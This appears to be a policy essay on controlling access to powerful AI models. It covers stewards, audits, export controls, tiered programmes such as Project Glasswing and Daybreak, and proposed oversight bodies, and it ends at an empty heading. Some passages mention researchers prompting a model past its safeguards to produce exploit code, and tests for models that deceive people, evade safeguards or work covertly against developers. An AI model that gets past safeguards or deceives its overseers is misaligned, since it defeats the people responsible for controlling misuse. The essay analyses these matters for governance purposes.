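# Stewardship and auditing to limit misuse of powerful AI while preserving transparency

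## What stewardship and auditing mean, and why secrecy and openness conflict

Stewardship and auditing are two ways to limit the harm people can do with powerful AI systems. A steward is a body that controls access to such a system and answers to others for how people use it. An audit is an independent check of an organisation's claims or practices against a standard, using information that is not public. Neither idea is new. Financial auditors inspect companies' books, and laboratories that make DNA to order screen the orders they receive. Both ideas became pressing in AI in 2026, when the makers of leading models began to withhold their models' strongest abilities from ordinary customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only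 trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities.

Outsiders need to know a fair amount about arrangements like this one before they can reasonably trust them, but some of that information is dangerous to publish.

### Misuse and dual-use capability

Misuse means the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause serious harm. A criminal gang might have a model find a way into a hospital's network, then lock the files for ransom. Someone else might have a model coach them through the laboratory steps of making a dangerous pathogen. Accidents, such as a model wiping a customer's database by mistake, are not misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, also ties misuse to deliberate acts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal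 for outside audits of the leading AI companies, defines misuse more broadly as any use that departs from a system's intended purpose, malicious or not. Its narrower term, "intentional misuse", matches the definition used here.

A dual-use capability can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The standard example from cybersecurity is finding software flaws. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit such flaws on its own. A software maintainer looks for flaws to repair them and an intruder looks for them to break in, but both do the same work until they find one. In biology, advice that rescues a vaccine researcher's failed experiment could also rescue a weapon-maker's. The model is probably a smaller part of the danger there. As the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out, harm to the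 public often also requires physical infrastructure and a means of distribution, and controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything a model contributes. Attacks on computer networks face fewer of these obstacles.

Dual use makes it hard to prevent misuse by having a model refuse bad requests. The same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and a safety filter usually has only the request to go on. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that filters therefore turn away some legitimate users and let some harmful ones through. Withholding the model altogether loses its benefits. As an alternative to releasing or withholding a whole model, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests a training method that isolates knowledge of fields such as virology and cybersecurity, so that a developer could serve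 different variants to different users. The tests used models of up to five billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Even if the method works at full size, someone still has to decide which user gets which variant.

### Hosted models, open weights and structured access

Whether anyone can enforce that decision depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can monitor, limit and end their use. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

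A developer that hosts its model can withdraw it after release and later restore access for selected users. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after their launch to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Two weeks later the government lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic could offer it again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

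Another drawback of downloadable models is that once copies circulate freely, nobody can tell who is running them or for what. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) call it a paradox that publishing a model can leave decision-makers knowing less about its use.

The theory behind controlled hosting goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model without giving them what they would need to copy or alter it. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two groups. With use controls, the developer vets customers, bans certain uses, caps the number of queries and shuts out people who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those rules by retraining the model or building their own version.

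Shevlane argues that it is hard to publish only the safe parts of a model because a model is both information and a working tool. An owner of plain facts, such as medical records, can reveal some and hide others. Know-how is harder to divide, because a user who knows enough to run the tool for good ends also knows enough to run it for bad ones. Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code that made it produce text, since its replies were often offensive. Users either had a chatbot that could not produce replies or found substitute code online and had a complete one. People can also pass a released file on to others, and the person who released it cannot take it back.

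Later proposals build on the idea. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) narrows access as capability rises, from anonymous use of simple teaching systems to structured access to frontier systems for vetted organisations. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) deals with differential access, which gives cyber defenders abilities that other users do not get.

None of this controls models that other people release. In September 2026, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models trailed their leading closed American competitors by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. That is a general estimate, and the gap in hacking ability may differ. If it is similar, restricting a hosted model gives defenders a head start of a few months.

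### Stewards and stewardship networks

Shevlane expected critics to object that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and replied that developers need not make the decisions alone. One suggestion was a central repository for models from many developers, overseen by a body that would decide how people may use each model and monitor whether they comply. Such a body would be a steward. A company, government agency or consortium could also be a steward if it controls access and answers to somebody for the result, but without that accountability it would only be a gatekeeper.

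Stewardship can be split between a company and a government. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the company ran the model while the Trump administration approved the customers, so an outsider with a complaint about who got access could have taken it to either one.

A stewardship network is either a steward and the organisations it admits, or several stewards bound by common rules on access, records and withdrawal. The group of defenders and infrastructure providers around Mythos 5 comes close to the first kind.

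These senses are narrow, and much of the literature uses the words more loosely. The OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement between governments, promotes "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". In the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, the duty falls on stakeholders in general, so this usage gives no particular person or body control over anything. Terms for access are used loosely too. Kembery and colleagues complain that people apply "open-source" to many different kinds of access. Readers who see "steward" in a policy document should therefore ask what the body can switch off and who can hold it to account.

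Suppose a steward hosts a model that finds software flaws and admits 50 member organisations, which use it to check their own systems. Together they run 1,048,576 sessions a month (2^20, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), or about 21,000 for the average member. Of these, 100 are misuse, roughly one in 10,500, and the steward does not know about them. They could be the work of a member's own employee or of an intruder with a stolen password.

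### One claim, four kinds of evidence

If this steward announces that "only vetted defenders can use this model", it is making a self-report, which is a statement about safety or misuse made by the organisation it concerns. The announcement has some value because the steward knows its own systems better than any outsider does, and its customers can hold it to a public claim. But the steward could make that claim in good faith while the 100 sessions continued.

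A capability evaluation would measure what the model can do. Testers might run it on programs with known flaws, count how many it finds, and see how many it can turn into working attacks. That would help to show whether the model is worth restricting at all. If a freely available model did nearly as well, the vetting would protect very little. The test would give no information about who logs in. (Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, so the word on a report's cover doesn't settle which of the two is inside.)

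An audit would test the claim itself. The auditor would first have to ask what "vetted" means, because without a written standard there is nothing to check against. The auditor would then compare the list of live accounts with the vetting files, try to get an account without qualifying for one, and look for other ways in, such as logins for contractors or the steward's own staff. A good audit could establish that, for the systems and period it covered, only organisations that met the standard had accounts. How much confidence that conclusion deserves depends on what the auditor could see and test, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of assurance levels to express it. Even a sound audit of this claim might miss the 100 sessions, because the claim covers only who is admitted, and an employee of a properly vetted member can misuse the model without making the claim false.

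Systems, software and users change, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Continuous monitoring, as they use the term, watches for changes that would undo an earlier finding. In this case, it would raise an alert whenever an account appears without a vetting file. Monitoring can keep an audit's conclusions current, but it cannot settle questions the audit left open. The steward's monitoring of its users' sessions is a separate activity, which an auditor would also want to test.

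Arrangements do not always fit one category. In November 2026 OpenAI announced what it called independent assessments by four outside research groups. It promised them some of the resources that its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An audit needs that kind of access, but much of the planned work evaluates how models behave. One group, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.

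Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection" and choose which staff the assessors may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article's verdict is harsh, and the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so a narrower conclusion seems safer. Readers have good reason to believe Apollo if it reports a problem, but less if it reports none, since OpenAI could have withheld evidence of one.

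### Why secrecy and openness conflict

Still, the exception for security risks has a legitimate basis, as the hypothetical steward shows. If it published the names of its 50 members, a journalist could judge whether they really are defenders, but an intruder would learn whose passwords to steal. Publishing its rules for flagging suspicious sessions would let outsiders check whether it is looking for the right things, but would also help a careful attacker avoid being flagged. Outsiders could learn the most from the session records, but these are the most dangerous to publish because they describe unrepaired flaws in members' software. A full technical account of the model would reveal trade secrets to the steward's competitors.

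Developers already withhold such details, including their analyses of how someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to matter more over time, partly because companies may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, where no outsider can test them.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell a careful steward from a careless one. A steward can say information is "withheld for security" to hide an embarrassment as easily as to contain a danger, and no one outside can tell which. In the example, secrecy might also keep out the people who could have noticed the 100 sessions.

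Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI balanced secrecy and openness in a joint statement published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They then told the public that the weaknesses exist, pose no immediate threat, and do not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, but they withheld the methods. A bank's security team can start replacing its old systems based on the statement, but it cannot use the statement to check whether the threat is as limited as the companies say.

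Oversight can itself be secret. The day after the joint statement, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency, the US code-breaking and signals intelligence service, scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no sources for this, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and, on the whole, approves of the government's approach. The checks may well be competent, but a customer, a voter or a rival company cannot tell whether officials held a model back for a good reason or let one through for a bad one.

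Shevlane, like Brundage and colleagues, thinks better design will resolve some of this conflict. Shevlane argues that structured access need not mean a lack of transparency, and borrows the example of a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else in it. An auditor can similarly read confidential files and publish only a conclusion. Financial auditors and the specialists companies hire to attack their own networks already handle sensitive material on such terms. But people who had to trust the steward must now trust the auditor, so they need to know who chose the auditor, what the steward showed and what it kept back.

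## Choosing who controls access

The answers depend largely on who the steward is. In the United States, a company took on the role in April 2026, and the government took over part of it in June. Others have proposed an industry standards body, a federation of local institutions, or rules that base access on a model's capabilities without specifying who enforces them. The table compares all five.

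| Steward | Who can refuse a user | Who can overrule the steward | Conflict of interest | What outsiders can see | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The company | No one by design, though a government may step in | It sells the model it restricts | Whatever the company publishes | Perhaps no one outside notices |
| Government | Officials, through licences or lists of approved partners | Courts and Congress, slowly | It wants the same abilities for its own agencies | The orders, but not the classified tests | One mistake can cut off every user |
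| Industry standards body | Still the developer; the body passes or fails models | The federal agency that supervises it | The companies it tests pay for it | Depends on rules nobody has written yet | Every company's model passes the same faulty test |
| Federation of local stewards | Each local board | The community, when the charter comes up for renewal | A board may go easy on its own members | The sources behind answers, and corrections to them | Damage stays local, unless the underlying model leaks |
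| Rules tiered by capability | Whoever hosts the model, within the rules | The body that assigns the tiers | Depends on who assigns them | The published criteria | A dangerous model lands in too low a tier |

### The developer alone

By early April 2026 Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, rather than releasing it generally, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations without naming them.

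Partners could scan their own code and open-source code, probe finished programs without seeing the source, and stage trial attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), in June it began admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In October it moved the members into a wider programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

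A developer can restrict access quickly because it already runs the model, knows it best, and needs no new law to do so. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, accepts that withholding Mythos Preview may have been the responsible course. She objects that one private firm decided this alone, with no public deliberation and nobody to answer to. An organisation that Anthropic turned away had no one else to appeal to.

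The company also earns money from the model. Restricting access costs it sales, though the restriction may also advertise the product. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some people saw the Mythos release as a publicity stunt. Suppose the hypothetical steward with 50 members is a developer, and it traces the 100 misuse sessions to its biggest customer. Expelling that customer would cost it money, and nobody outside would know if it decided not to. Vetting partners doesn't guarantee that outsiders are kept out either, and people without authorisation did get into Mythos Preview. Anthropic itself wrote in April that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for this work in the medium term.

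### The government

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. As part of the testing process, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

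The order is public, but the threshold is not. According to Stanger, the framework went privately to a handful of companies in early August and will stay unpublished. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but under powers set out in a published law. The American order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital or software firm that officials leave off the list cannot use it to sue.

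Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much blunter tool, export controls. On 9 June Anthropic had launched one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter that restricted both versions without ordering a shutdown. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide either one to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States.

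The US government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it took both models offline for everyone, including the vetted defenders using Mythos 5.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud division was one of the Glasswing launch partners. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws, and every model it tried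 could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

The restrictions were lifted in two stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. That gave more than 100 American companies and federal agencies access to the model, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

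Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, which carried a Reuters report on the letter.

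There is a good case for giving governments this power, because officials know things about foreign attackers that companies do not, and they answer to courts and voters. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it acts under a statute and through a transparent process grounded in technical facts. The June directive largely failed to meet these conditions. According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress in July that the directive had gone through no interagency review and had needed none. Its legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown points out that companies had relied on three Commerce Department opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, for the view that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but the controls lasted only 18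 days, which gave a court very little time to act.

Officials have conflicts of interest too. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) asks whether a similar report about GPT-5.5 would have brought OpenAI a similar letter. No one has shown that the dispute caused the directive, but outsiders cannot rule it out when the test is secret and the government gives little explanation. Sexton also doubts the government's capacity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, has a budget of $15 million, and she recommends at least $100 million a year.

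### An industry standards body

On 14 July, two weeks after the controls were lifted, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an organisation somewhere between a company and a government agency. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

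The new body would set benchmarks, and any model that passed them would count as "frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for attempts by the model to deceive people or get around its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Industry would provide most of the money, because the work needs expensive specialists and a lot of computing power. Hassabis also wants the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, so that companies cannot train their models to pass.

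The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which could block a release from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September still relies on voluntary commitments.

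FINRA can bar individual brokers from the industry, but Hassabis's proposed body could not bar individual users. It would decide whether a model is fit for release, while the developer would still decide who gets an account. In the running example, the 100 misuse sessions would continue even if the model passed every test. The proposal therefore mainly addresses the risk that a company releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and vetting users would require a separate arrangement.

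### Whether companies can oversee themselves

Stanger's deeper objection to the plan is that a company that sets up its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review, and for how long. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company created in 2020 to make final rulings on disputes over what people may post, and eventually funded with more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped the company's fact-checking and rewrote its rules on speech without consulting or warning the board. Stanger considers an industry-funded standards body the same arrangement by design.

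The similarity is real, but she overstates it. No public authority backed Facebook's board, so the company lost nothing by bypassing it. A federal agency supervises FINRA, and under Hassabis's plan a company that failed the mandatory test would lose access to the American market. Her criticism applies much better to the voluntary phase, when a company could stop submitting its models. The length of that phase would matter a great deal, but Hassabis says only that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests work.

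Defenders of company control can answer that no one else can do the job, because only the developer has the model's full records, staff who know how it behaves and the means to change it. The events of June partly support this. Anthropic trained the new filter in about two weeks, and Hassabis expects the companies to help write even his independent body's tests at first. But Anthropic, government testers and private specialists had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon's researchers still reported a way past them. People outside the developer can therefore also know a model's weak points, although Amazon is hardly a typical outsider.

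Even if only the developer has the skill to operate the access controls, someone else can decide how they are used, as the Trump administration did when it approved the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside steward could tell a developer to suspend an account, and the developer's engineers would do it. The steward would then need some proof that they had, but checking it would demand less of the steward than running the model.

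### A federation of local stewards

Stanger would instead spread control among many small institutions. Civil society would found and govern the system, and she sees public libraries as its natural hosts. Universities would give technical advice but not govern, because they depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits. Users would have to prove their identity and location to reach the most dangerous capabilities, and everything else would stay open. They could also take their accumulated history with them when they changed providers.

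The basic unit is a "Kami", an idea from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of the University of Oxford. The word stands for Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence and borrows the Japanese name for a small spirit that belongs to one place. A Kami is an AI system that serves a defined community under three limits:

- A charter states what the system is for, and it has no business outside those ends.
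- A compute cap sets a ceiling on the processing power it may use, and so on how much work it can do.
- An expiry date ends the charter unless the community's board votes to renew it. Most software runs until somebody objects, and here the default is the reverse.

Stanger imagines a county historical society with a Kami that draws on a century of deeds, land surveys and local newspapers. A resident asks about her grandmother's farm and gets answers that cite the box and folder of each source. When she spots a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The Kami's charter lasts three years. If the board does not renew it, the Kami is retired, but the archive is kept.

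Stanger says none of this is hypothetical and points to Taiwan, where 447 citizens deliberated online about fraudulent advertisements in 2024 and their concerns shaped a new law within months. This is decent evidence that ordinary people can weigh a technical question and that a government can act on the result. It is much weaker evidence that a library board can run an AI system, and no evidence that fifty boards could keep a dangerous one away from people who would misuse it. Funding may be easier to find than proof that the plan would work. Stanger estimates that a founding federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and a full national build $50 billion to $75 billion over five.

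The design would help against some kinds of misuse. A single company or government that controls everyone's access could turn the system against the people who depend on it, and a federation would leave less for any one of them to seize. Compute caps would hamper crimes that need volume, such as sending a million tailored scam messages or scanning thousands of networks for a way in. Local boards may also know their users personally, which is a better identity check than most websites have. Expiry dates would shut down neglected systems that an intruder might otherwise take over.

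The caps do little to prevent misuse that needs only a few good answers. Someone trying to make a pathogen might want help with one failed step, which takes about as much computing as a question about farming. Stanger accepts that unverified strangers should not be given such capabilities, which is why she wants identity checks at the top tier. But these checks have to be the same everywhere, or an attacker will apply to the most careless library. Portability makes this harder, because a user expelled by one steward can take his history to another unless the stewards share a list of exclusions. Some central body would have to keep that list and set the standard for the checks.

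A Kami that can talk fluently about land surveys is almost certainly built on a general-purpose model, and somebody has to train that model and decide what it knows. If the local stewards only rent access to it, its host still controls access for all of them. But if each steward holds a copy of the weights, an attacker can get the model by stealing from any one of them.

Local control also makes misuse harder to detect. In the running example, an intruder with stolen passwords at all 50 members could spread the 100 misuse sessions evenly, so each local steward would have to find two among about 21,000 sessions a month. Someone who could see all the sessions together would have a better chance of noticing that they belong to one campaign. Yet Stanger also promises users privacy, with operators able to prove what software their machines run but unable to read what users do on them. That seems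 right for the historical society, but for a model that finds software flaws, it would remove the evidence a steward most depends on.

A federation therefore looks like a good way to run the many AI systems that are not very dangerous, and it would prevent a few companies from controlling them. It would still need a central gatekeeper for the more dangerous systems.

### Rules tiered by capability

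Deciding which systems are dangerous enough to need that gatekeeper is the business of tiered rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts systems into three tiers, and its rule for assigning them is simple enough to write down. Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 on four scales: its capability (C), how independently it acts (A), how much harm a failure could do in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

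T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Suppose the hypothetical steward offers its flaw-finding model to universities for teaching. The educational use alone would suggest Tier 1, but if testing shows that the model can write working attacks, its capability score is 3, and so is its tier. The rule therefore prevents a developer from getting a lower tier for a powerful model by describing it as a classroom aid.

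Taking the maximum also restricts many systems that are not especially dangerous. Any system offered for autonomous operation falls in Tier 3, which only vetted organisations can access. Coding agents that work unattended for hours are now ordinary commercial products, but read literally, the rule would put them in the same tier as a model that designs cyberattacks.

A second rule limits access within a tier. MAIAM measures breadth of access from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously). The permitted maximum falls as capability, independence or possible harm rises, and increases with demonstrated safety. The paper gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so two regulators could both follow the rule faithfully while one admits 50 organisations and the other 5,000.

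Someone also has to enforce the tiers. MAIAM considers letting developers assign their own systems to tiers, which is fast but unverified, or having governments write thresholds into law, which is authoritative but slow and coarse. It recommends independent evaluation bodies instead, such as national AI safety institutes. This again raises the question of who runs and funds such a body. Anthropic already has its own three tiers for cybersecurity users, so a developer can run a tiered system without giving up any control. For any such scheme, RUSI would want to know who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

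### Open-weight models and the value of a head start

All of these stewards have power over a model only while it runs on computers controlled by them or by a company that obeys them. Some could also regulate the publication of its weights. Hassabis wants his tests to cover open and closed models alike, and MAIAM would keep the weights of frontier systems off public download sites. But many developers who publish weights work abroad. TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would make Chinese companies submit their models. MAIAM concedes that some developers will publish weights regardless of the rules.

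A steward can therefore protect only the lead that closed models have over open ones, which Mozilla put at just over four months overall. In June, RUSI questioned the usual claim that open models run some months behind. It reported that some were approaching the best hosted systems in cybersecurity tests, although closed models kept an advantage in the hardest kinds of exploitation.

For that harder work, the lead may be longer than four months. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. That puts their arrival between December 2026 and June 2027, roughly 8 to 14 months after Project Glasswing began. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, and its forecast covers rivals' models in general, so downloadable ones could come later. For routine work, there seems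 to be no lead left if Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon case.

The benefit of the delay depends on how defenders use it. In Project Glasswing's first eight weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. At that rate, they would find over 20,000 in four months. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking the reports, notifying the software's maintainers, and getting repairs written and installed, rather than finding flaws. If maintainers could repair 1,000 a month, about 16,000 would still be open when attackers got a comparable model. Doubling the repair rate would protect more people than another month or two of secrecy.

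A repaired flaw protects everyone who installs the update, even if a steward never gave them access to the model. But the owner of software that no one else uses gets no such benefit and needs access to the model itself. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers to need the strongest tools of this kind. By its June expansion it had made room for about 200 organisations. Admitting more organisations sooner would put the lead to better use, but it would also give intruders many more accounts to steal.

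## Admitting users, watching use and withdrawing access

To admit more organisations without letting in more intruders, a steward needs to check who each applicant is, which organisation they belong to and what they want the model for before granting access. It then needs to assign a level of access, set conditions, monitor sessions, investigate suspicious ones and, if necessary, suspend or expel the user. OpenAI has published instructions for most of these steps in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it started in February 2026 and now calls Daybreak.

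### Checking identity, organisation and purpose

Individuals must be at least 18, hold a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a longer process for organisations. An administrator submits a form, an outside company, Persona, verifies the business, and OpenAI then checks whether the applicant is eligible and suitable. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security expertise and planned defensive work. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval, according to OpenAI's overview of the programme.

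Purpose is much harder to check than identity. Persona can confirm that a company exists, but information about what the company will do with the model comes mainly from the company itself. Reviewers therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the applicant already does security work. These favour established firms over applicants such as a volunteer who maintains widely used software alone. OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which sounds like a matter of judgement, although in April it had promised objective criteria that would let in legitimate defenders of all sizes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).

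According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a person who fails the check may get another attempt, but support staff cannot override or explain the result. This policy is defensible because an explanation would teach a fraudster what to fix, but it leaves an honest applicant with no way to correct a mistake. A steward could avoid both problems by having a second person re-examine the file without disclosing the details.

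Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and invited their owners to apply again. Its notice doesn't include the number of accounts or the nature of the fault. The fault had probably let people through without a complete check, since OpenAI responded by removing access.

Anthropic has admitted far fewer applicants than OpenAI. In April it was giving about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported, while OpenAI was expanding access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying the company should not be the only one deciding who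 gets its tools. But OpenAI still reviews every application.

Since November, Anthropic's restricted model has been Claude Mythos 5.2. The company still vets the organisations it admits to its three-level programme. Vetted users get abilities that Anthropic's public models might block, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* (2026).

Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers are closer than they look. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), estimated that thousands of people probably had access through Anthropic's 40 or so organisations. A steward that admits an organisation relies on it to choose its employees well and to close their accounts when they leave. OpenAI relies on its business customers in the same way, but it checks individual applicants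 itself.

### Assigning a tier

Approved applicants do not get full access. In August, OpenAI replaced its three-level scheme with two tiers above ordinary access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The table shows the arrangements in late November 2026. "Fewer refusals" means the model accepts security requests it would otherwise turn down.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
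| Who can get it | Any customer | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Approved organisations, with a few individual exceptions |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs | Authorised trial attacks and research into new flaws |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
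| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

In its ordinary service, OpenAI screens requests with a filter and has also trained the model to decline some of them. Blue removes the filter for approved defensive work but keeps the model's trained refusals. Red adds specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

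OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test that shows the difference. OpenAI sent the models requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or gaining higher privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. So Blue hardly differs from ordinary access for the riskiest work, but it helps with everyday requests that a cautious filter blocks by mistake.

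OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example from the earlier scheme. A user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw to check that a repair held. The default model declined, but the model for verified defenders built it. When the user then asked to run the demonstration against a live server, only the most permissive model did so. Running it could damage the server, and the model cannot independently verify whose server it is.

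Each tier boundary excludes some honest people. An independent researcher with Blue can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with standard safeguards, and cannot apply for Red. Some researchers complain that Blue's limits disadvantage them against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Their complaint is fair wherever an open model can do the same job.

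### Setting conditions

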